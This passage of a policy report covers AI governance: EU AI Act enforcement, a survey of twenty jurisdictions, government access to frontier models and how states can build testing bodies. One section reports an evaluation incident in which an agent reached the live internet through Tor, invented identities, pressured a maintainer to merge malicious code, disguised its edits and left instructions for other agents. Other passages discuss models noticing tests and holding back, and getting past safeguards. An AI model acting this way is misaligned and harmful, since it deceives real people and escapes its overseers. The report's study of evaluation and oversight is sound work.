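The Office also has few staff. *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026) reports that its evaluation unit had 36 staff just before enforcement began, and *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112* (Uuk, 2026) gives a figure of about 40 for the AI safety unit in October. The chairs of the Code's safety chapter had wanted 100 staff. Axel Voss, a German member of the European Parliament from the Commission president's party, said enforcement was not at the level he would like.

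The EU's procedure for fines was still a draft in mid-October. Under the draft, the AI Office would have five years to impose a fine, and any of six investigative steps would restart that period, up to a limit of ten years (Rijo, 2026, *EU draft lets AI Office restart 5-year fining clock*). A fine imposed after ten years might still deter other companies, but the model in question would be long obsolete.

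Other parts of the Act will apply even later, because the Digital Omnibus postponed the rules for stand-alone high-risk systems, such as those used in hiring, to December 2027 and the rules for AI inside regulated products to August 2028. By March 2026, seven months after the deadline, only eight member states had told the Commission which national authority would be its point of contact, according to the Chinese business outlet Yicai. These delays affect companies that use AI more than frontier developers, which answer directly to the AI Office. A hospital's scheduling assistant may therefore go unexamined for longer than the model it runs on.

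### A survey of twenty jurisdictions

Few other governments have got even this far. Schwab and colleagues surveyed twenty jurisdictions, counting the EU as one. Between 8 June and 30 July 2026, five researchers searched statute books, gazettes, regulators' guidance, national strategies and draft bills for provisions on four subjects: assessing systemic risk, evaluating models or verifying claims about them, prohibiting uses or capabilities, and reporting serious incidents. They worked from the original texts, not summaries or news reports. An AI model proposed much of the coding, and a researcher checked each entry against the source. When a complete search found nothing, they recorded the absence as a finding. Outside experts then reviewed the results for every jurisdiction.

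The search produced 101 legal and policy documents with 382 relevant provisions. The survey gives the number of jurisdictions that address at least three of the four subjects as sixteen in its abstract and fifteen in its conclusion. The difference may be Germany, whose own documents cover only two subjects, while EU law covers the rest. South Africa has no relevant provisions, having withdrawn its draft AI policy in April 2026.

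Only 85 of the 382 provisions (22%) are in binding law that is in force. The EU has 26 of these and Brazil has 18, together more than half, while ten jurisdictions have none. Three quarters of the binding documents do not define general-purpose AI, so a developer may struggle to tell whether they apply to its models.

Nearly four in five of the 144 bodies that the survey identified had their powers before they became responsible for general-purpose AI, and only nine are dedicated AI regulators. One advantage of relying on existing bodies is that a bank supervisor, for example, already knows its banks and can question them at short notice. This reliance also explains why so many duties fall on banks, courts and online platforms, which these bodies already regulated, and so few on the companies that train models.

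The survey's most important finding for oversight is that no jurisdiction outside the EU imposes a binding duty on a model developer to have its model evaluated. The abstract states this without exceptions, but the section on evaluation counts Article 30 of Korea's Framework Act as a binding provision that applies to whoever built the model. The wording of Article 30 probably explains the discrepancy. It requires companies that provide high-impact AI only to make an effort to obtain verification or certification beforehand, so a company that tried and failed could claim to have complied. The abstract's claim is therefore right in substance, though Korea comes close to being an exception.

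The survey measures documents, and oversight in practice can be stronger or weaker than they suggest. A Japanese expert told Schwab and colleagues that companies understand ministry guidance to mean "obey", so Japan's lack of binding law makes it look weaker than it is. The framework also draws on the EU's Act, which helps the EU score well. Neither caveat weakens the finding about developers much, since informal pressure like Japan's works best on companies with a lasting presence in the country.

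### Korea, Brazil and Kenya

Korea has gone furthest of any state acting alone. Its Framework Act, which took effect in January 2026, requires "AI business operators" to assess and manage risks. This category includes both developers and the businesses that use their models. A decree issued under the Act places a model in the most advanced class only if it used more than 10^26 operations in training, uses state-of-the-art technology, and has a sufficiently severe potential impact.

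Mistral Large 4, by the earlier estimate, falls between the EU and Korean thresholds. In the EU, Mistral would therefore have to show that the model carries no systemic risk, while in Korea the model falls outside the class automatically. The Korean law refers to critical infrastructure, public health, fundamental rights and financial stability, but does not name catastrophic risks such as biological weapons or loss of control.

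The penalties differ even more. As passed, the Korean Act caps administrative fines at 30 million won, less than €20,000. A fine that small gives a frontier developer little reason to comply, though it may do so anyway to stay on good terms with a government that is also a large customer.

Brazil has many binding rules on AI but none for developers. A 2025 resolution by the council that governs its courts requires audits of the impact assessments for AI that courts use, and a 2026 resolution by its electoral court covers people who distribute synthetic campaign material. A broader AI bill, number 2338 of 2023, would put duties on developers, but it has been before Congress for more than three years. The version that the Senate approved in December 2024 allows fines of up to 50 million reais per breach, or 2% of a company's turnover in Brazil.

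Kenya has no binding rules on general-purpose AI, but a 2026 bill would introduce them. Besides imposing the duties on providers mentioned earlier, the bill would have a regulator accredit independent AI auditors and would create an Artificial Intelligence Commissioner with enforcement powers. Only four of the AI-specific bodies in the survey have such powers, counting the Kenyan office, which doesn't exist yet.

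| Rules | Who has duties | What triggers them | Who checks | What follows a breach |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, in force | Developers | 10^25 operations, or designation | The developer; the AI Office can test | Fines of up to 3% of world turnover; recall |
| Korea's Framework Act, in force | Developers and users of models | 10^26 operations and two further conditions, for the top class | Mostly the company itself | Fines of up to 30 million won |
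| Brazil's court resolution, in force | Courts | A court's use of AI | Auditors of the court's own assessment | Orders to correct the problem |
| Kenya's AI bill, not passed | Providers, among others | The provider's role, with no compute threshold | Auditors accredited by a regulator | Enforcement by a new commissioner |

Korea shows that a middle power can pass a law that applies to foreign developers without having a market as large as the EU's. Nobody has yet tested whether such a law can make a developer do something it doesn't want to do. The Kenyan bill, if passed, would be a harder test, because a developer could leave Kenya and lose little.

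### Whether EU rules protect people elsewhere

Kenya might not need much law of its own if developers changed their models to satisfy the EU and then sold the same models everywhere. With privacy, companies rebuilt their data systems to comply with the EU's 2016 data protection law, and many found it simpler to use the new systems worldwide than to keep the old ones for other countries. Commentators call this the Brussels effect. Switzerland may be relying on the EU AI Act to have the same effect, which is how an expert who reviewed the survey explained the country's lack of AI rules.

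In a 2026 paper that Schwab and colleagues summarise, Christoph argues that AI is different because a developer can separate compliance from the product. It trains one model and sells it everywhere, then writes thorough risk assessments for European customers and brief ones for everyone else. The brief assessments cost almost nothing, since training was the expensive part. Kenya's government would then know far less than Germany's about a model used in both countries.

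Iradukunda (2025), whom the survey also cites, replies that the safety measures in the EU's Code act on the model itself, and that customising models for each market would cost too much. CSET similarly argues that no developer is likely to train a second model using more than 10^25 operations just to avoid European law. But it concedes that the Code's influence could be limited, because developers may choose their own way of complying with the Act.

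The two sides disagree less than it appears, because Christoph accepts that frontier models could be an exception if the EU's requirements force changes to the model and the EU specifies them early enough. The remaining dispute depends on which safety measures are part of the model and which surround it, and the Code contains both kinds. If a developer filters dangerous material out of the training data, the resulting model is safer wherever people use it. Protecting the weights from theft also helps everyone, since a stolen model can do harm in any country. But the developer monitors users and restricts access to risky functions on its own servers, so it could easily vary these measures by country. Developers send their risk reports to the AI Office, and a Kenyan regulator has no right to read them.

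Refusal training, in which a developer teaches a model to turn down harmful requests, is a harder case. It changes the weights, which supports Iradukunda's argument. But it happens after pre-training, so a developer could make a stricter European version and a looser one for other markets without paying for the largest training run twice. The cost argument is therefore weaker than CSET suggests for anything done late in development. Developers probably keep to one version because two are more trouble to test and maintain, and because it would cause a scandal if a journalist discovered that Africans were getting the less safe one.

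A government could test whether a developer protects both places equally by sending its model the same set of dangerous requests from Berlin and from Nairobi on the same day and comparing how often it refuses. Equal refusal rates would show only that the developer treats the two places alike, since it might have trained the model that way without any European law. A gap would be strong evidence for Christoph's view. Almost any state could afford the test, and a state that found a gap would know which protections it had to secure for itself.

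Even on the optimistic view, the EU's strongest power applies only to its own market. If the AI Office ordered a recall, the developer would have to withdraw the model from the EU but could keep selling it elsewhere.

### Drafting a duty that works

A state that legislates must decide whom the duty binds, what triggers it, who checks compliance, and what happens after a breach. A weak provision on any one of these can make the others ineffective.

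Only duties placed on the developer can affect decisions about training, but they work only if the developer would be unwilling to lose access to the state's market. Smaller states may do better to require local buyers to obtain evidence from the developer. Singapore's health guidance and the British competition authority's work both address the models themselves from within a single sector, but neither can compel anyone to act. The enforceable sectoral rules in the survey all apply to systems already running inside a supervised organisation.

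A legal duty should have a trigger that both the developer and the regulator can check. A compute threshold works well if the state can also designate efficient models that fall below it. Most jurisdictions instead use a verbal description, often of "generative AI", and a company can argue at length about whether its model fits. Borrowing a trigger from an existing law is also risky. For example, a duty to report breaches of personal data does not apply when a model gives a patient the wrong dose without leaking any records.

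The most common arrangement is self-assessment, which 90 of the survey's 136 provisions on evaluation allow or require. Only 30 allow an independent third party to do the assessment. Most provisions also name a type of test without saying what would count as failing it, which leaves the company to decide. Disclosure requirements are similarly weak. Fewer than a quarter of the provisions on risk assessment require anyone to send the results to a named authority, and 65% expressly do not require this.

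Legislators can sometimes fix an existing law more easily than pass a new one. The Dubai International Financial Centre, a business district with its own commercial law, restricted certain uses of AI in 2023 but had no way to verify compliance. In 2026 it used its data protection commissioner's existing powers to add a scheme for accrediting outside certifiers.

The penalty for refusing a duty has to hurt the developer more than it hurts the state. Velmark, the invented country in the earlier stress test, could require its public hospitals to buy AI only from developers that let an independent laboratory test the model and that send the results to the health ministry. If its main supplier refused and the ministry switched the service off at once, the hospitals would lose at least €4.5 million a day, while the developer would lose only one modest contract. The developer could guess that Velmark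 would back down within a week. The ministry would do better to bar the supplier from new contracts and renewals, and let current ones run out while the hospitals move to another supplier.

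## Getting access to models and keeping it

Even if Velmark's main supplier agreed to independent testing, the ministry and the developer would still have to settle what access the laboratory would get. An ordinary customer account would satisfy a loosely worded contract, but the ministry would learn little from it about what the model can do.

### What each level of access can show

Anyone with an account can test a model through its public interface. This is cheap and shows what ordinary users can get the model to do, but the tester can't distinguish what the model is unable to do from what its safeguards prevent. Suppose a tester sets the model 100 hacking exercises. The safeguards block 90, and the model solves 6 of the other 10. Without the safeguards, it might solve anywhere from 6 to 96.

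The tester may be measuring the wrong model. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), when a filter blocks a request to Claude Fable 5, the user gets a notice and an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, handles it instead. A laboratory that overlooked the notices would attribute Opus 4.8's answers to Fable 5.

Testing a version of a model with its safeguards removed or relaxed gives a much better measure of its capability. Some developers already make such a version for selected customers. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for its September models describes Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 as one model in two configurations. Fable is for general use, while Mythos has looser safeguards on biology and cybersecurity and is available only to vetted users. A laboratory with access to both could use Mythos to measure the model's hacking ability, then use Fable to measure how much of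 that ability the stricter safeguards block. Mythos's safeguards may still block some requests, so the measure of hacking ability could be too low.

Testers also need permission to make many attempts. If a trick for getting past the safeguards works once in 100 tries, a laboratory must try it 299 times to have a 95% chance of seeing it work at least once (1 − 0.99^299 ≈ 0.95). If it works once in 10,000 tries, the laboratory needs about 30,000. A developer that monitors for misuse would probably close an ordinary account long before then.

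Reasoning records are the intermediate steps that newer models write out before they answer. Developers often show customers only a summary. The full record can help a tester work out whether a model failed an exercise because it lacked the skill or because it recognised a test and held back, although a model can leave its real reasons out of the record. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists as a limitation that models may notice evaluations more often than the company believes.

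A testing laboratory that has a model's weights can retrain the model to stop refusing requests, which gives the best estimate of what a thief could do with it. The laboratory can also study the signals inside the network and be sure that nobody changes the model during the tests. But every extra copy of the weights is another that could be stolen, so a developer may prefer testers to work on its own servers. Laboratories don't need to negotiate for access to open-weight models.

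Models that a developer uses only inside the company are the hardest to reach. Outsiders can't buy access to them and may not know they exist. A tester with access could examine dangers that arise before release, such as a model breaking out of its test environment or helping to build its successor.

### Ways to secure access

Most government testing of frontier models relies on voluntary agreements. Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026) reports that the US government has them with Google, Microsoft, xAI, Anthropic and OpenAI. The two sides can reach an agreement quickly and include things that would be hard to define in a statute, such as help from the engineers who built the safeguards. But the developer can also end the agreement quickly, and a tester that depends on being invited back has a reason to soften its criticism.

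A law can compel access from developers that would never volunteer it, and it treats competitors alike. The EU's AI Office has this power. But legislation takes years, the level of access it specifies may be out of date by the time it passes, and companies may hand over only what the text requires.

A government can also make access a condition of sale, as Velmark's health ministry could. It can specify the model version, the number of attempts and the delivery date in a contract without asking parliament, but this works only for models the developer wants to sell.

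If a developer's home government forbids it to share a model, a foreign state needs an arrangement with that government to get access. Such an arrangement can cover several developers at once, but the home government can withdraw it or demand something in return, perhaps on trade or defence. States on poor terms with the United States or China are unlikely to get one.

### Foreign access to Mythos and Fable

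In early April 2026, Anthropic gave about 50 organisations access to Claude Mythos Preview, a model unusually good at finding flaws in software. They used it to search their own programs, in a scheme called Project Glasswing. On 2 June the company added about 150 organisations in more than 15 countries, according to Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026). The new organisations included suppliers of power, water and health care, and a few undisclosed Indian organisations, as Free Press Journal's *Few Indian Entities Get Access To Anthropic's Mythos AI Model* reports.

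This access was for defence. A water company that scans its code with Mythos learns where its own software is weak, but it has no reason to investigate what the model could do for an attacker or whether Anthropic's safeguards work. A government could still ask the partners on its territory what they had found. Anthropic also said it would favour safety testers, among other groups, in later rounds.

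On 9 June Anthropic released two stronger models, Fable 5 for the public and Mythos 5 for a small number of Glasswing partners. Three days later, the US government issued an export control directive to suspend access to both for all foreign nationals. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says the directive covered foreigners inside the United States, including the company's own employees. Anthropic could not reliably check its users' nationality, so it switched both models off for everyone. Its other models stayed available.

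The government's letter gave no details of its concern. Anthropic later attributed the directive to a report by Amazon researchers, who had bypassed Fable 5's safeguards and got the model to identify several software vulnerabilities. In one case, the model also wrote code showing how to exploit the flaw. Anthropic replied that eight other models it tested, some much weaker, could produce the same demonstration. If that is right, the directive kept very little from attackers. But the company had an interest in saying so, and foreign governments couldn't compare its account with the government's evidence.

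Access came back in stages. On 26 June the Commerce Department let more than 100 American companies and institutions use Mythos 5 again, according to The Business Times' *US allows Anthropic to release Mythos AI to ‘trusted’ US organizations* (2026). The department lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned worldwide on 1 July, after 19 days. Foreign organisations waited longer for Mythos 5 because Anthropic was still discussing with the government when its international partners could have it.

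Anthropic had improved its filters by then. It promised to give US agencies expanded access to future models and their safeguards before release, and to lend the agencies technical staff and computing power. Anthropic made no comparable promise to any foreign government in the announcement, although a flaw in Fable 5 could harm users in every country.

OpenAI accepted restrictions without a directive. Two White House offices asked it to limit its next model, GPT-5.6, to partners that the government had approved. According to a source cited in Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026), the reason was the model's "Mythos-like" capability. OpenAI released the model to about 20 companies on 26 June. In a memo quoted by The Information, chief executive Sam Altman told staff that the government was approving access "customer by customer". Quartz (2026) reports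 that OpenAI released the model to the public on 9 July, after the administration agreed.

OpenAI said this kind of process shouldn't become the long-term default, partly because it kept the best tools from "global partners". But the White House has kept much of its control. Both companies now need government approval for the list of partners that get their most restricted models, according to The Next Web's *The White House is now deciding who gets access*. Officials call the scheme voluntary, but people familiar with it told CNBC that it isn't. A hospital group in Velmark that wanted Mythos would therefore need the US government's approval as well as Anthropic's.

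### The block on British testers

The UK's AI Security Institute shows how much access a non-leading state can get through developers' voluntary cooperation. The government set it up in November 2023 to test the most advanced models, and leading developers have let it do so before release. Bloomberg describes it as the world's best-funded government-backed AI body (cited in Stan (2026), *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests*). Yet it has no legal power to demand access to a model, and only legislation could give it that power (Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026), *Britain’s AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*).

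The institute helped test Fable 5's safeguards in the weeks before the June launch, but Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 on 1 September without having the institute test it first. According to Kelly (2026), in *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body*, this was the first time the company had left the institute out of pre-release testing. METR, an American non-profit that evaluates AI models, did test Mythos 5.1. Anthropic said that only US organisations could have access for now, and that it was working with the US government to include foreign partners as quickly as possible.

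*Anthropic did not submit Mythos 5.1 to UK AI Security Institute* (Jones, 2026) reports that the institute tested Astra, OpenAI's most advanced model, that same week. So either Washington was not keeping every new model from the British at that point, or it had already finished with Astra.

The reason became clearer on 24 September, when Politico reported that the Office of the National Cyber Director had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to withhold new models from the institute until US agencies had tested them. Two days earlier, Anthropic had launched Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna (Kelly (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*). A senior official told Politico the administration did this with every new frontier model "because they're American companies", and wanted to secure US systems before partners received the models. A British official confirmed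 the request to Bloomberg.

Making the British wait is partly reasonable, because a model that finds flaws in widely used software is dangerous until somebody repairs them, and each additional tester might leak what it finds. But waiting could mean the British never test a model before its release. If US agencies take 30 days and the developer launches on the thirtieth, the institute has no time left. It could still open a customer account afterwards, but would get only the public version. Testing in parallel would avoid this problem, and each government might catch something the other missed.

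The Telegraph reported on 11 October that the White House had dropped the request, according to *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models* (The Straits Times, 2026). In *UK to call for AI security as White House reverses ban*, Butcher (2026) credits private lobbying by Kanishka Narayan, Britain's AI minister, for the reversal and says the restored access also covers Google DeepMind. The White House didn't immediately answer Reuters' questions. Neither article mentions written terms that would prevent a repeat.

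Cavanaugh and Camilleri count 17 days between news of the request and news of its reversal. For Mythos 5.1, the interruption lasted at least 40 days from the model's release. Ten other countries have set up similar institutes, often with British help. If the best-funded institute can lose access this easily, the others have little reason to count on keeping theirs.

### Whether access should be a legal duty

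A legal right to test would let the institute test models without a developer's invitation. It could publish an unwelcome finding without risking its next test, and it could demand the same access from every developer, whether or not that developer had cooperated before.

A duty could also help a willing developer resist pressure from its own government. In September the White House made a request, which a company can more easily refuse if British law requires the opposite. A duty wouldn't have helped in June, because the directive had legal force and Anthropic would have been very unlikely to break American export law to satisfy a British institute. A British statute can therefore protect access if the company changes its mind or comes under informal pressure, but not if the US government issues a binding order.

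The argument against a legal duty to provide access is that the institute would lose the help developers now give voluntarily. Even if Parliament requires a company to hand over a model, it can't easily make the company's engineers be candid about where the safeguards are weakest. A developer's lawyers might take over its dealings with the institute and provide only what the law requires.

The duty could also mean that the institute gets models later. It would most naturally apply to models on sale in Britain, so a resentful developer could comply by delivering the model on launch day. If the law required 30 days' notice, the developer might launch in Britain a month after other countries. British customers would then wait while the institute tested a model already in use elsewhere.

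Nobody has good evidence on how much goodwill a state would lose by passing such a law. Most leading Western developers signed the EU's Code even though the AI Office was about to gain a power to require access, but they signed a year before it could use that power, and it doesn't seem to have used it yet. Anthropic and OpenAI have both said they want something more predictable than what happened in June. Anthropic called for a "statutory process" for blocking unsafe models, and OpenAI called for a repeatable process for releasing models. Both were addressing their own government, though, and a company that welcomes one clear US law might still object to twenty different laws abroad.

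Britain could keep the voluntary arrangement and give ministers a reserve power to demand access from a developer that refuses. Cooperative companies would notice little difference. This approach looks best for a country with a large market and an institute whose tests developers find useful. Velmark has a small market and would gain less from copying it.

Cavanaugh and Camilleri put more weight on making the institute less dependent on early access. They want it to help British testing companies become trusted suppliers and to do more research on how to verify claims about AI. This work would be useful whatever Washington decides, but the government wouldn't learn from it what the next model can do. The measures Butcher expected Narayan to announce in October dealt with reporting security breaches and protecting government departments from attack, and didn't include a right of access either.

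### Models that stay inside the company

Early access, whether voluntary or compulsory, usually begins when a company plans to release a model. If a company kept its strongest models for internal use, even out of caution, outside testers whose access depends on a release could not test them. Anthropic's August *Risk Report* has sections on unreleased models and internal use, but the company decides what to publish in them.

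A model that a company keeps for internal use can still cause harm. The company can use it to write software and conduct research, and thieves can steal it. In the same report, Anthropic judged that for several forms of misalignment, catastrophic harm was more likely to come from use within the company than from customers' use.

The US government has the same difficulty, though it is better placed than any other. President Trump's executive order of 2 June provides for a framework under which developers can voluntarily give the government access to a model up to 30 days before its wider release (Fortune, 2026). If a company uses a model internally for six months before releasing it, that access begins after five months at the earliest, and if the company never releases the model, it never begins. By August, officials had decided to review only closed models, and it was unclear whether they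 would ever publish the details (TechCentral.ie's *Trump admin to review 'closed' AI models before release* (2026)). Other governments therefore can't easily find out what the US government tests for, and its findings are even harder to obtain.

One solution is to station testers inside the company, where they can examine a model while its developers are still deciding what to do with it. Anthropic agreed to such an arrangement with the consultancy Accenture in September, and the companies expect to invest at least $1 billion in this work over five years (Anthropic's *Partnerships*). The consultants have no duty to inform foreign governments, and the US government could presumably object if they tried.

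A non-leading state could instead set conditions on the developer's sales of older models in the country. To keep selling them, the developer would have to say whether it was using a stronger model internally and, if so, let an agreed tester examine it. The EU might be able to insist on this. A developer would probably refuse a smaller country, because it would be exposing its most valuable secret to keep a few contracts.

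## Setting up a body that can test models

A smaller country that can't find out what a developer keeps in-house can still test the models on sale, if it has skilled staff. The work is closer to a laboratory experiment than a routine inspection, because testers have to build much of their equipment and then work out what the results mean. The UK has the most experience of any non-leading state, and its AI Security Institute (AISI) has published enough about its staff, its results and one serious accident to show other governments what the work involves.

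### From a danger to a result

A useful test starts from a specific threat. Velmark's health ministry, for example, might ask whether somebody with ordinary computing skills could use the model to get from one infected hospital laptop to the patient records. The question specifies the attacker, the target and the harm, so the testers know what would count as success. They wouldn't know that if the ministry only asked whether the model could help hackers.

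They then build a task that stands in for the threat. For the hospital, they could copy its network onto their own servers, fill it with invented patient records, and hide a file that only an intruder who had reached the records could read. Security engineers call such a simulated network a cyber range. The hidden file lets a computer score each attempt without a person judging how close the model came. Biological threats are harder to turn into tasks, since no responsible tester would let a novice try to make a pathogen. Testers have to use harmless procedures that need similar skills, and then debate how similar those skills are.

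The third step is elicitation, which means drawing out everything the model can do. The testers switch off safeguards where the developer allows it, and give the model plenty of time and the software tools that an attacker would have. A model that fails in a chat window may succeed with a command line and a day to work. Under Appendix 3 of the EU Code of Practice, which covers model evaluations, signatories should match the effort that a realistic misuser could make, and should minimise the risk that a model hides its abilities.

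Testers need a baseline to interpret a score. They can have professionals attempt the same task, or compare novices who have the model with novices who have only the internet. Both methods are slow and expensive, so testers often run an older model as well. If a model that has been public for a year does equally well, the new one adds little danger.

Models behave differently from run to run, so testers also have to repeat the task and say how uncertain the result is. One example is *The Last Ones*, a 32-step AISI range that simulates an attack on a weakly defended company. *Claude Mythos Solves 32-Step AISI Hack In 6 Of 10 Attempts* reports that an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview completed it in 3 of 10 attempts and a later version in 6 of 10. This apparent doubling could be due to chance. If the two versions were equally good and the nine successes were split between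 them at random, the later one would get six or more about 18% of the time. The better evidence of progress is that the later version also solved an industrial control range, which no earlier model had managed, in 3 of 10 attempts.

Appendix 3 sets three standards for a rigorous evaluation. Internal validity means the result is correct for the test itself. It wouldn't be if, for example, the testers had accidentally left a password where the model could find it. External validity means the result is a fair guide to what would happen elsewhere. AISI's ranges were weak on this for some time, because they lacked active defenders and didn't penalise a model for setting off alarms. Reproducibility means other people can repeat the test and get consistent results. This conflicts with keeping tasks secret, which matters because later models may train on any task the testers publish in full. A testing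 body can avoid most of this conflict by sharing its tasks privately with another laboratory.

Finally, the testers report their findings. They should normally tell the developer first, so that it can fix any weakness before criminals learn of it. The ministry that asked the question needs an answer it can act on, such as which hospital systems to repair, and the public can have a version without details that would help an attacker.

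### The British institute's staff and money

AISI has over 100 technical staff, including senior people who used to work at OpenAI, Google DeepMind and the University of Oxford. By spring 2026 it had tested more than 30 advanced models, according to the annual report of DSIT, the science ministry that housed it. Computer Weekly reports that the government said in July it would move the institute to the prime minister's department.

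Ordinary civil-service pay would attract few of these people. AISI's job advertisements in 2025 offered technical staff between £65,000 and £145,000 a year depending on seniority, about half of it as an allowance on top of the normal salary. Frontier developers can pay several times as much. AISI therefore also advertises benefits that are hard to get elsewhere in government, including early access to the best models, plenty of computing power, and a structure meant to work like a start-up.

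The institute grew out of a task force that the government launched in 2023 with £100 million. In October 2026 the government announced another £120 million for the institute, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *UK pledges more funding to guard against AI risks*. The Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026) gives a larger figure of £500 million, but that money also pays for cyber defences and for protecting schools, hospitals and councils. AISI doesn't spend all of its own money on testing either, and has committed more than £15 million to research grants.

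Other countries already benefit from some of this spending. AISI gives away Inspect, its software for running evaluations, so a new body doesn't have to write its own, though it still has to write the evaluation tasks.

### The Zero Energy range

Zero Energy, the hardest range AISI has built so far, took five months to design, build and secure. The security firm SpecterOps helped, and Britain's National Cyber Security Centre reviewed the design. The range has stronger security than earlier ones and, unlike them, no weak path planted for models to find, so a model has to discover a way in that the range's builders didn't intend.

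AISI disabled the models' cyber safeguards before testing them. The results below are from Constantin (2026), *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*.

| OpenAI model | Runs solved | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 that finished | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | – | – |

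GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded twelve times in a row, but a model with a true success rate of 78% would do the same about one time in twenty (0.78^12 ≈ 0.05), so we can safely conclude only that its rate is at least 78%. Some of GPT-6 Astra's runs didn't finish. Leaving them out is fair if a server crashed, but inflates the success rate if the model was stuck.

GPT-5.6 Sol's failure shows that the range wasn't easy. It also shows how fast hacking ability has grown, since OpenAI released that model only in the summer. An earlier AISI evaluation, of OpenAI's GPT-5.5, had already suggested that such gains were not limited to one model family.

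AISI's chief executive, Henry de Zoete, wrote that "we expected this range to hold for a lot longer." Once a model solves every run, the success rate can't show whether the next model is better, although time and cost still can for a while. If the average run cost about as much as the median, GPT-6.2 Astra's twelve runs used only about $2,000 of model time, which is very little compared with the cost of five months of specialists' work. A testing body spends most of its money on people who build tests, and it has to keep replacing the tests.

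AISI switched off the safeguards to measure the models' full ability. The figures are therefore more useful for estimating what a criminal could do after stealing the weights or bypassing the filters, and they don't show what an ordinary ChatGPT user could do.

### Nineteen unsanctioned actions

In late July 2026, AISI was comparing a new cyber range with an existing one, using seven models and 122 runs. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, its security team noticed on the morning of 28 July that data was leaving a test system through Tor, a network that disguises where internet traffic comes from. One of the agents (models that carry out long tasks on their own) had gone onto the live internet and was trying to insert malicious code into a real open-source program.

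The agent ran on Anthropic's Mythos 5. It had researched the program's maintainers, invented several online identities, and used them to press one maintainer to approve the code. When someone publicly challenged the submission, the agent edited its earlier activity to make it look harmless. The maintainer rejected the code. AISI stopped the runs and isolated the machines within an hour of the alert, and its investigation has found no resulting harm.

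A search of all 122 runs found 19 unsanctioned actions in 10 of them. Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions, in 9 of its 43 runs (21%), and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two in a single run. The 21% should not be treated as Mythos 5's normal rate of misbehaviour, because the runs influenced each other. One agent had left messages on the code-sharing site GitHub offering to cooperate, with instructions for reusing its accounts, and later agents found and used them. Most of the actions belonged to one connected series.

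No agent broke out of its sandbox, the environment that separates it from AISI's other systems. AISI had given the agents internet access so they could download tools, and had switched off the developers' filters. Nobody had told the agents to leave real people alone, since AISI hadn't thought that necessary for models with alignment training. In some runs, a faulty prompt also led the agent to treat the task as unsolvable within the intended limits.

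Researchers disagree about how much to read into this. Stokel-Walker, in *Anthropic and OpenAI AI agents showed signs of deception during safety tests*, quotes Melanie Mitchell of the Santa Fe Institute: "You ask an AI system to hack, and it hacks." She thinks talk of rogue AI hides the human decisions that made the incident possible. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the testing company Apollo Research, takes the incident more seriously because similar behaviour keeps appearing at several developers, all of which have strong commercial reasons to prevent it. Mitchell is right about the open internet connection and the missing instructions. But some agents broke the limits even when they had what they needed to solve the task as intended, so faulty prompts can't be the whole explanation.

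The more practical lesson for a government planning its own laboratory is that a public testing body can harm third parties. AISI had no dedicated system for monitoring the evaluation live, and it noticed the problem through general monitoring three days after the behaviour began. It is now adding live monitoring that can block an action, tighter control of internet access, and checks that each task can be solved within the rules. It also plans an independent review by METR. A new body should have all of these in place, and decide who pays for any damage, before it runs its first evaluation.

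### Other ways a test can go wrong

Testers can easily stop a run too early without noticing the mistake. GPT-6 Astra's median time on Zero Energy was 42.6 hours, so a tester who ended every run after a day would have recorded at most 5 successes instead of 11. A 15-hour limit would have cut GPT-6.2 Astra's score from 12 to at most 6. The usual warning sign is a score that keeps rising as testers add time or better tools. If they double the time limit and the score doesn't rise, they can be more confident that they have found the model's real ability, though a better set-up might still raise the score.

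A model may also recognise a test and behave differently. AISI can't yet say when the Mythos agent understood that it was dealing with real people, or to what extent it thought they were part of an exercise. If an agent thinks everybody is fictional, its behaviour is weaker evidence of how it would treat a real maintainer. Testers can check for this problem by setting two versions of the same task, one with obvious signs of a test and one disguised as routine work. If a model took a forbidden shortcut in 1 of 50 obvious tests and 10 of 50 disguised ones, the difference would be hard to explain by chance. Equal rates wouldn't rule out the problem, since the model may have recognised the disguised tests too.

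Test results can be correct but arrive late. AISI tested GPT-6.2 Astra from 10 to 13 November, OpenAI launched it within about a week, and the public learned the result on 1 December. OpenAI and the British government could have had the findings earlier, but a hospital in another country would have had the model for about two weeks before it could read them. Testing quickly takes equipment as well as staff. Twelve runs of about 15 hours each total roughly 185 hours, which fit into four days only if several run at once.

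### What AISI's directors told the prime minister

On 29 November 2026, AISI's two directors warned in the *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute* (de Zoete and Burnikell, 2026) that AI companies now use AI to build their next models, and that there is evidence this is speeding up development. They were highly uncertain how far it would go, including whether AI might eventually build better AI with no human involvement.

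Burnham read the directors' main conclusion to a parliamentary committee the next day, according to the transcript published in *Today's AI debate with Andy Burnham* (Byrne, 2026). The directors were still very unsure, but they believed that AI could outgrow people's capacity to supervise and control it if development continues on its current course. They also wrote that current safety techniques have significant limitations, and that no reliable evidence shows these techniques will be adequate for substantially more capable systems (The Straits Times, *Britain's Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action*, 2026).

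The first of these statements is a forecast, and the directors attached no probability to it. It deserves attention mainly because few people outside the developers have tested as many unreleased models as the institute's staff have. The statement about evidence is easier to check, because a developer with good evidence that its methods would work on much stronger models could refute it by publishing that evidence. The government had announced the extra £120 million a month before the directors made these statements, which makes it less likely that the institute was raising the alarm to get more money.

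### Smaller institutes

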